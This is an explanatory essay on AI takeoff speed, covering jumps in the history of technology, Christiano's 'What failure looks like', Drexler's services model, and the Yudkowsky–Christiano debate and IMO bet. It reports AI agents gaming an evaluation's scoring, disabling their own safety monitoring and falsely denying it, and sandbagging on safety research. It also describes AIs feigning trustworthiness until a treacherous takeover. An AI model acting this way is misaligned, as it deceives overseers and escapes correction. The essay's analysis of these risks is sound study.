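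Computing power was becoming exponentially cheaper, which could make progress either smoother or more abrupt. Progress is smoother if more computing power can substitute for a missing insight. But some insights are valuable because they let researchers use more computing power. Suppose such an insight improves an AI as much as ten times the hardware would on a small machine, and as much as a thousand times the hardware would on a very large one. The later someone finds it, the bigger the jump, because machines will be larger by then. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second, though he was very uncertain.

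These are good objections to the claim that AI progress *must* be smooth, but they do less to show that a jump is likely. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff after writing them. He also gave a reason for AI's usefulness to grow steadily even if researchers overlook big ideas. People can fill in for the skills an AI lacks, while an animal in the wild has no such help and needs every skill itself.

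Ngo thought the dispute mattered less than people supposed, because even Christiano's continuous takeoff was much faster than most experts expected. He suggested grouping Christiano and Yudkowsky under "fast takeoff" and comparing both with people like Hanson, who expected AI to make the economy grow exponentially at a faster but steady rate.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano treated steady progress as the default, which would be wrong if jumps are common in other technologies. AI Impacts had been collecting cases of such jumps since 2015. Discover reported that the project was offering $50 to $500 for strong historical examples and had so far listed two large jumps. These were nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors that physicists began to discover in 1986.

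By April 2020 the list was longer. The researchers had looked at 37 trends, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that had each clearly and abruptly advanced some measure by more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Another five events had advanced a measure by between 10 and 100 years of progress.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the project's main page, covers 38 trends and has much higher totals. It lists 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress, including 39 worth more than a century. These totals include jumps that broke less clearly from the earlier trend. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had at least one of more than a century.

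Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, some 3,400 times its weight. The best chemical explosives are less than twice as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* describes the advance as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram. But the first nuclear weapons were so expensive that they weren't clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

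Travel across the Atlantic shows how a threshold can produce a jump. AI Impacts found at least seven jumps of more than ten years of progress in the speed of passenger crossings, including two of more than a century. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record, because none could fly that far. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was much faster than any ship. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had the range in 1903, it would have been only slightly faster than a ship, and there would have been little or no jump. Defenders of a jump in AI need cases like this, in which a system improves for years while still unable to do the whole job, then becomes just good enough to do it and is immediately far better than what it replaces.

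Other jumps made little practical difference. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, sent its shells some 40 kilometres up, about six times the previous record for any man-made object, but it had almost no effect on the war. Many of the jumps were in particular features like height or size. A large jump in one feature is much easier to achieve than one in overall value, because a designer can sacrifice everything else for it. This fits Christiano's view fairly well, since he expected steady progress in usefulness but not necessarily in every feature.

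AI Impacts (2015) treats the rate of 15 trends out of 38 as no more than a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and were paying the public to suggest more. This selection helps explain why the rate seems high, given that AI Impacts had called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" in 2018.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in 2020 by surveying 50 technologies that he hadn't chosen for their jumps. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had made a big jump. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, the rate falls to 8%. Sempere judged each case quickly, so the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. It is still higher than one would guess from the claim that jumps hardly ever happen.

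A jump just as AI reaches human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point. If a third of technologies make one large jump over a century, only about one in thirty makes it in any given decade. Someone who expects AI to jump at human level needs a reason for that timing, and the arguments from evolution, feedback and thresholds were attempts to give one.

Measuring jumps in years of progress, as the study does, works well for technologies that improve slowly but causes a further problem when people apply the results to AI. If some measure of AI doubles every six months, a two-year jump suddenly makes a system sixteen times as good, and a ten-year jump makes it about a million times as good. AI Impacts would record only the ten-year jump, but a sixteenfold jump might still give a laboratory an important advantage over its rivals.

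## What the case for AI risk became without a sudden jump

By 2019 many safety researchers doubted that one AI would leap from roughly human level to superintelligence, but few of them had stopped worrying about AI. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, examined the reasons they now gave. They had offered several quite different ones, mostly in blog posts that were much less detailed than Bostrom's book.

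### The steps that need a jump

Bostrom's argument starts from the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Adamczewski identified three later steps that depend on a discontinuity: a single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, its makers get no chance to solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and it makes a treacherous turn before any weaker AI has tried one and failed.

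All three could still happen without a jump, but each would need a new argument.

One reader, who summarised the piece for a newsletter, pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, whereas the newer worry depends on the gap between AIs and people. Suppose a thousand AI systems are about equally capable, and all are far more capable than any human. None can overpower the other 999, but humans may have little say in what the thousand do.

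Adamczewski also discussed dangers unrelated to alignment: misuse of AI, war between great powers, and competition that slowly erodes things people value. These could also arise without a sudden jump, but he thought they would rarely threaten humanity's whole future.

He found it hard to tell which argument motivated which researchers. A commenter added that many people who relied on the older argument probably thought a jump was unlikely, but still likely enough to prepare for. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's toll bridge.

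### Garfinkel and the brain in a box

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had become interested in AI risk by reading *Superintelligence* and had at first found it convincing. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, interviewed him at length for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. (They published the interview in July 2020, but Garfinkel said they had recorded it about a year earlier.)

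Garfinkel thought the classic arguments took for granted a scenario he called the "brain in a box". For years AI does only narrow tasks and has little effect on the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a system about as good as a person at nearly everything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a great deal about what such a system would do next, but Garfinkel could find very little written in defence of the jump that produces it. He didn't recall anything in *Superintelligence* that compared the jump directly with gradual progress.

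In the alternative he described, AI takes over more tasks each year while individual systems slowly become more general. By the time the first AI can do everything a person can, it is far better than people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems already exist.

He expected people in such a world to be better prepared, and to meet mild versions of each safety problem before severe ones. His example was a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object. Researchers had already seen a crude form of deception in a system that could do no harm.

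Garfinkel's answer to the treacherous turn was that if millions of AI systems are in use and some of them are inclined to deceive, people should catch a few. If each attempt has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that fifty attempts all go unnoticed is only about half a per cent. But this calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Fifty copies of one model might all judge the same moment too risky and wait, in which case watching all fifty would reveal little more than watching one.

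He also doubted that developers would first build a very capable AI and only then look for the right goals to give it. If they reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or rip open the cushions. Nobody would buy that robot, so its makers have to solve a small alignment problem before they can sell it.

Garfinkel gave estimates that he called somewhat made up. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, and his estimate of the risk of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He still gave at least a one-in-three chance that technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than a 5% chance that, if it did, the shift would take two years or less.

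He compared his objections to finding gaps in the proof of a theorem that may still be true. He still thought AI safety was worth working on, but he was uncomfortable urging people to abandon other good careers for it based on a book with gaps in its argument and a few blog posts.

How much gradual progress helps depends on what people do with the time. Garfinkel compared it to climate change, which people saw coming and still handled badly, though far better than if the climate had changed overnight. One reader of Adamczewski's piece was confident only that a takeoff of 200 years would be slow enough. The reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement after each one. Some countries would ban the research, and others would speed it up, believing that smarter systems would help solve the problem.

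### Christiano's two failures

The most influential of the newer arguments was probably Christiano's *What failure looks like*, posted in March 2019. He thought the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers was probably wrong, and he described two other ways people could lose control.

In one of Christiano's scenarios, people get what they can measure instead of what they want. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A campaign can test which message makes Bob vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable version of their goals, and Christiano expected AI to speed this up because it can search through far more strategies.

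In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI pursues measurable goals that don't fully match what people want. For a while, people notice the problem and improve the measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to AI, which again pursues something measurable. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really do get richer for a while, and countries that slow down fall behind.

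The other failure is closer to the old story. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training tries out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
2. An AI that wants influence can score well, because pleasing its makers is a good way to get influence.
3. Its makers therefore can't easily tell it from an AI that simply wants what they want.
4. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, they make seeming trustworthy the best strategy for gaining influence.
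5. These systems behave well until people have become so dependent on automation that they couldn't recover if much of it failed at once. From then on the systems have less reason to cooperate.

The trigger might be a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few AI systems fail, the disruption puts others in situations their training didn't cover, and the failures spread. It could also happen quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that nobody carried it out.

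This is a treacherous turn carried out by many systems, none of which has to be far ahead of the rest. People can lose control in a week even if the systems' abilities rise smoothly throughout. The least certain part is how often training produces AIs that seek influence. Christiano said he didn't know, but he offered one reassuring possibility, that training might make an AI roughly well-behaved before it is capable enough to fake good behavior for its own ends.

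The newsletter writer thought that, in both stories, people might not fix the AIs while they are still weak. An early fault might be easy to see but hard to correct, and the AI might be "aligned enough" to be useful anyway. For example, a cleaning robot that threw away some of its owner's things would still sell very well if the owner never missed them.

Christiano expected some small disasters along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he added that if people are good at dealing with small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one that frightens them into a larger response. The failures that remain will also tend to be the ones they can't detect.

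In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he explained why people couldn't simply reverse course later. He imagined them delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done. The AIs would be doing almost everything in the world, wouldn't want to go back, and could stop people from trying.

Christiano wrote that both problems would be worse if progress were fast. He thought that if takeoff were fast enough, much the same thing would happen inside one laboratory and would start to look like the picture he had rejected.

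### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist whose work Yudkowsky had relied on in 1998, was by then also at Bostrom's institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether the most powerful AI would be an agent. He preferred to think of AI systems as products that provide services, such as translation or engineering design.

Drexler summarised the idea that January in workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI automates tasks, and AI research consists of tasks, so developers will automate more and more of AI research, which will speed up the automation of everything else. In the end AI can provide a service for almost any task, including the task of creating new services. The collection of services is then generally intelligent, although no single program in it needs to be.

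Drexler's picture includes an intelligence explosion, possibly a very fast one. But the improvement happens across many tools, teams and companies, with people setting the goals, and no AI has to rewrite itself. He argued that by the time anyone could easily build a self-modifying agent, the world would already have superintelligent services, so the agent would add little and have no great advantage over everyone else.

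Garfinkel gave two reasons one might expect specialised systems to prevail over general ones. Training two programs to play one Atari game each was easier than training one program to play both well, and economies tend to become more specialised as they grow. This part of the forecast has held up poorly. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared, and the leading companies went on to build general models and turn them into agents. Drexler was closer to right about how AI would speed up AI research, since developers have automated that research one task at a time.

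Drexler warned that even under his model, advanced AI services could help bad actors, supply people with addictive products, and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

### Did the argument change, or only the odds?

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who has written about humanity's long-term future, said in a podcast interview that the newer arguments had little in common with those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky except the conclusion. If he is right, people replaced most of their reasons but kept their conclusion, which raises the question of whether they believed it because of those reasons.

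Sammy Martin replied in a 2020 LessWrong essay that the change was much smaller, and that researchers had lost confidence in the jump but kept nearly everything else. In his reading, the old argument showed that an AI above human level in every relevant ability would improve itself very quickly. Christiano accepts this, and he and Yudkowsky would predict much the same thing if such an AI appeared in a world with no other AI. They disagree about whether progress before AI reaches that level would speed up steadily or change pace all at once.

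Martin is right about growth, since AI in Christiano's forecast becomes about as powerful as in Yudkowsky's and ends up improving about as fast. But the argument that rapid growth leads to catastrophe depends on the three steps Adamczewski identified, and continuity weakens all of them. So researchers could mostly keep the argument that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful, but they had to rework the argument that this ends badly.

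### A soft takeoff with one winner

In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo defended one of those steps, arguing that a soft takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He put the chance at 30% or more. He assumed that Christiano was right and that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If change comes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that length. The leader could also keep its discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. It would then have the largest stock of ideas even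 if the rest of the world discovered more in total.

Christiano objected that no project can do without the rest of the economy. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself still needs chips, energy and other people's technology, and projects that trade for these would advance much faster.

Kokotajlo then found a worse problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader needs a thirty-year lead to take over. It is three years ahead, a tenth of what it needs. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the leader needs a lead of only three years, but its rivals can gain 300 ideas in under four months, so it still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

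Locality depends on how concentrated research is, so the original argument works better if the leader makes most of its progress alone. A project whose own AI does nearly all its research can stay the same amount of time ahead while the lead it needs gets shorter, like the leader on the accelerating curve in the first section. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share.

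He also doubted that a company would have to defeat a government. It could gain control of one through lobbying and political campaigns, perhaps after its own AIs had gained control of the company. By then, though, the catastrophe he found most plausible was a version of Christiano's second failure.

### What researchers thought in 2020

To see how far opinion had moved, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligence, Christiano's two failures, war and misuse.

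The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two failures, leaving half for dangers that don't require AIs to take control against people's wishes. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. No scenario was a clear favourite, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

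These answers don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, because the question assumed one. Some respondents may also have given the superintelligence scenario a lower probability only because they had come to expect a different disaster to happen first. But the survey supports Adamczewski's impression that people who worked on the same problem no longer had the same scenario in mind.

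### Learning from each generation

If takeoff is continuous, working on current models is useful practice for working on later ones. *continuity assumptions* gives the example of a developer who repeatedly tests a large model for signs of deception during training and can expect to see clumsy attempts before skilful ones. Testing like this works much less well if there is a large jump in capability, and so does using each model to help align the next.

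OpenAI endorsed this reasoning in March 2025 in its statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to see the arrival of AGI as a single discontinuous moment, and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrived suddenly, it argued, developers could only prepare for that moment, so they should treat current systems with much more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019, when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It argued that if progress is continuous, developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. OpenAI therefore releases models step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

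Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release of GPT-2, called this a rewriting of history. OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that caution did not depend on expecting a sudden jump. He worried that the new account shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to delay a release, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

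Brundage's complaint seems fair. Continuity is a reason to expect useful evidence from each release, but it doesn't show that any particular release is safe. Progress that is continuous inside the laboratory may also not look continuous to the public. If a company improves its models every week but releases only one a year, everyone else sees a jump with each release.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, has objected that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, we will have more than one shot at getting alignment right. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* answers that the break comes when a model first becomes able to take over. If an AI will try to take over only when its chance of success is above 50%, a version with a 49% chance does as it is told, while the next version, with a 51% chance, tries to take over despite being almost equally capable. If earlier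 versions were also scheming, developers learned very little from their good behaviour.

This requires every version to be patient and to judge its chances well.

### The agent incidents of 2026

By 2026, enough capable agents were in use to test the prediction that weaker systems would fail visibly first. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored.

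The incident fits the continuous view well. It was a serious failure by systems that were nowhere near able to take over the world, and people found out and could study it. The agents also seem to have prioritized the measurement over what their makers were trying to measure, which resembles Christiano's first failure. But hundreds of similar agents went wrong together, which weakens the hope that many systems will provide many independent warnings.

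*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) covered two cases that OpenAI described later that month, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied having done so. Garfinkel said we should expect almost exactly this, a false denial that people see through. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

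OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and its practices changed. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research began testing its monitoring of internal agents that summer, the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It also shelved a model planned for October that had fallen short in alignment tests.

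It is less clear that the warning worked outside the company. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. A three-month delay makes a warning much less useful when each generation of models lasts only a few months. OpenAI released a new flagship model in November, so the incidents delayed development without stopping it.

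Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In another incident that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute later reran the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it can't detect tests, its developers measure a rate of 5%. If it detects four tests out of five, they measure 1%, although it still misbehaves 5% of the time in real use. A model that had really become safer could produce the same result.

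OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a related difficulty. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as research to make AI more capable, and it didn't say that it was holding back. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. People did discover it, which counts in favour of the continuous view, but partly because staff happened to notice the model abandoning solutions that worked.

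Weaker systems have failed visibly before stronger ones, as Garfinkel and others predicted, and these failures are good evidence of what can go wrong. But the absence of failures is much weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, at least in tests that a model can recognise as tests. Developers therefore have to learn more from watching models in real use, where mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

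## Defenders of hard takeoff after 2020, and the bets that tested them

Yudkowsky did not join the move towards continuous takeoff. In September 2021 he objected to Christiano's 2018 essay section by section in a chat channel, and Christiano joined him there. They settled very little, but they described their expectations more concretely than before and looked for predictions that would show who was right (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

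### Smooth causes, abrupt effects

Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly powerful one, and that it would already transform the world. Yudkowsky agreed that the weaker AI would come first, but he thought a precursor with 95% of the technology might have almost none of the effect. For example, the physicists in Chicago had a nearly critical reactor an hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

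Yudkowsky had earlier used the nuclear reactor as an example of how a tiny change in a cause can decide the outcome. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next round, almost none remain after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22 million.

Christiano replied that AI progress is already self-sustaining, because people do the research. AI adds to their work and overtakes them when it is about as productive as they are. If AI's contribution starts at about 1% of the human contribution and doubles every year, research runs at 1.25 times its original speed in the fifth year, 1.5 times in the sixth, and twice in the seventh, when AI contributes as much as people do. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when doubling them in a year would already be enough.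 He argued that if some system could go foom in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

Christiano's argument for continuous takeoff depends on people using AI for research as soon as it helps. He admitted that if they refused to or couldn't, and then one day started, a hard takeoff would be very likely. Yudkowsky expected something like that. He imagined a strange, powerful prototype whose earlier versions nobody had used much, because they weren't good enough or because large companies were slow to adopt them. AI companies have been quick to use AI in their own research, which favours Christiano on this point.

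Yudkowsky also thought Christiano was assuming a world without what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are things a person could find out but few people know. In such a world, everyone can see which line of research leads to powerful AI, so nobody can spend a billion dollars on it before somebody else has spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky thought that in reality, technology often develops outside the areas where most people are investing. A trillion dollars might go into AI while the decisive prototype came from a neglected part of the field.

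### Would the economy give a warning?

Christiano defines slow takeoff as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

His reason was that regulation and slow adoption hold back everything except an AI strong enough to get round them. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. If approval takes 300 days, designing the vaccine in an hour instead of a day speeds up the whole process by about 0.3%. Better construction robots don't help much where it is illegal to build houses. Yudkowsky thought that a company about to end the world might also be able to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end before regulators approved it.

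Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build factories, solar panels, robots, chips and power lines. He also pointed out that Google already made up about 1% of the American economy. If Google and similar companies grew to between 10% and 20% of it, AI could have a large economic effect even if most other companies didn't adopt it.

Yudkowsky's argument is a stronger objection to the four-year test than to continuous takeoff, because even a gradual takeoff would fail the test if laws kept AI out of the economy. World output has grown at roughly its usual pace since 2021. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast but doesn't contradict Christiano's, since he didn't expect fast growth to have started yet.

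### Choosing the trend afterwards

A week later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed whether AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind put AlphaGo's strongest successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the rate Christiano estimated, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five.

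Some of the gain came from running the program on more hardware, and games that a program plays against itself tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Christiano first estimated about five years of extra progress, then raised that to about ten less than three hours later, after rechecking the figures. The first estimate is well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump, and the second is right at it.

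Yudkowsky suspected that someone had found, in hindsight, a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That is a good answer about the trend line, but he still had to decide afterwards how much to subtract for hardware and self-play, and those decisions changed the result by a factor of two.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which technologies were good comparisons for AI. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels, and regarded nuclear weapons as the most extreme plausible case. Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers' aircraft was as good a comparison as the bomb, and that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry that has one. Christiano replied that inventions usually start small and become industries before they matter very much. He said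 that even the bomb came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

When Christiano and colleagues continued the discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned whether the usual history of inventions was relevant. He argued that it is a fact about the physical world whether an algorithm exists that can reason scientifically as well as people without huge amounts of computing power. This is true, but nobody knew the answer, and how often other technologies have advanced in sudden jumps is still some evidence about one we don't understand.

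### Why they struggled to find a bet

That autumn Yudkowsky thought he might have found a counterexample in EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. By one estimate, a version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier program, would have needed about four times as much experience to do as well.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this was surprising. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not far from the trend. Few people had worked on the problem, and learning Atari games quickly had almost no economic value. He would have been really surprised if the same paper had been crucial to making robots work, because much larger and better-funded teams were working on that.

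Yudkowsky complained that whenever he named an event, Christiano replied that his own predictions were about conditions too different from the present. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky was picking out isolated events that Christiano would have given about a 10% chance. If 20 fields each have a 10% chance of a jump, we should expect two jumps, so pointing to two doesn't show that Christiano was wrong. To gain an advantage, Yudkowsky would have had to predict beforehand that jumps were more common, and accept the loss when most fields improved steadily.

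Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet partly because each was most confident about a different period. Christiano made his strongest predictions about fields with enormous investment, which AI didn't yet have. Yudkowsky made his about what happens after an AI passes some threshold of generality, and said the future before that point is mostly unpredictable. He wouldn't have been very surprised if AI coding tools had stagnated for five years, or if most programmers had adopted much better ones within two. A forecast that broad is hard to refute, but it also deserves little credit when one of the outcomes it allows happens.

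Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on economic growth. In a later comment, Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, caused by automation. Four years at 10% compound to 46%, so this is a much weaker condition than a doubling. Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when takeoff was too close to leave time for four such years, a problem Christiano had described in September as "you don't get to win until doom".

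That September, Christiano forecast that investment in AI would rise from tens of billions of dollars a year towards trillions, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions a year, mostly on chips and data centres for AI, so Christiano was much closer. He also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large profit margin and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, but over the next four years its shares rose far more than those of TSMC, the manufacturer he compared it with. Yudkowsky had declined to make a prediction about Nvidia.

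### The Olympiad bet

They finally agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for teams of pre-university students. The students attempt six very hard problems over two days, and about 8% of them win gold medals.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI would have the same time limits as in the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge for AI developers. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure. They staked no money, but Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit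 as a forecaster if an AI won gold.

An event is evidence for whoever thought it more likely, and the ratio of the two sides' probabilities determines how strong that evidence is. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in their favour.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

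Someone who initially thought each man equally likely to have the better model would go from 50% to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky after a gold medal. Someone who began at 20% would go to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the person at 50% would have moved only to 48%, because both men had thought that outcome likely. One reader thought that even doubling the odds was far too large an update, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed, and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

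In July 2025 two AI systems reached the standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the IMO's coordinators gave Google DeepMind's system 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, for solving five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and also scored 35.

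There was still some room to argue about the terms. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, which neither company did, but Yudkowsky had said in advance that his forecast was about technical ability, not public release. He had also given the end of 2025 as his deadline, while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest. Christiano said in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet, that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. The July results met both deadlines. The market resolved to yes that December, and Christiano confirmed the result.

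Neither system solved problem six, which was consistent with Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance of a solution. This is only weak evidence in his favour. Even if Yudkowsky had put the chance at 8%, the failure would favour Christiano by only 96 to 92.

### What a gold medal says about takeoff

Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the credit he offered Yudkowsky. He thought a win would suggest that takeoff depended more on social factors and engineering effort than on the slow, smooth scaling of models. But he said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

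The bet compared two people's forecasts, so a win for Yudkowsky doesn't necessarily support hard takeoff. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would give a gold medal a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%, and another put it at 30%. If a believer in continuous takeoff had also said 30%, the gold medal would favour that person's forecast over Yudkowsky's by nearly two to one.

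The result came earlier than forecast, but it built on earlier progress. DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard a year before, with 28 points, although experts had to translate the problems for them and the systems needed two or three days of computing. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals showed better reliability more than new abilities. It cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and the silver-medal system had solved one rated 40.

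So the AI systems were partly lucky with the problems. Only one other contest in Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. Christiano had anticipated this possibility when he explained why he couldn't put the chance of gold below 8%. He thought that one of the four contests AI could try was fairly likely to be easy for a machine.

Public forecasts had also been catching up for years. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes a series of median predictions for the first gold medal:

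| Date of forecast | Median prediction |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The largest revision to the forecast, 14 years, came three years before the medal. The medal would have looked like a huge discontinuity to anyone still relying on the 2021 forecast, but people who kept up with the field were off by only about a year.

How the two companies reached this result gives some support to each man's view. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans*, a team of three at OpenAI began the project only a few months before the contest. A colleague said that few people had believed in the research idea behind it, which sounds like one of Thiel's secrets. But Google got the same score there with a somewhat different method, so OpenAI gained no lead from the secret.

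AI's later progress in mathematics is better evidence for Yudkowsky than the medal itself. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and he took Yudkowsky's view to imply that it would move through quickly. In mathematics, AI went from a silver medal in 2024 to solving famous open research problems in 2026. People could follow this progress from one model to the next, but it took only two years, which is not the slow passage Christiano expected.

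### The sharp left turn

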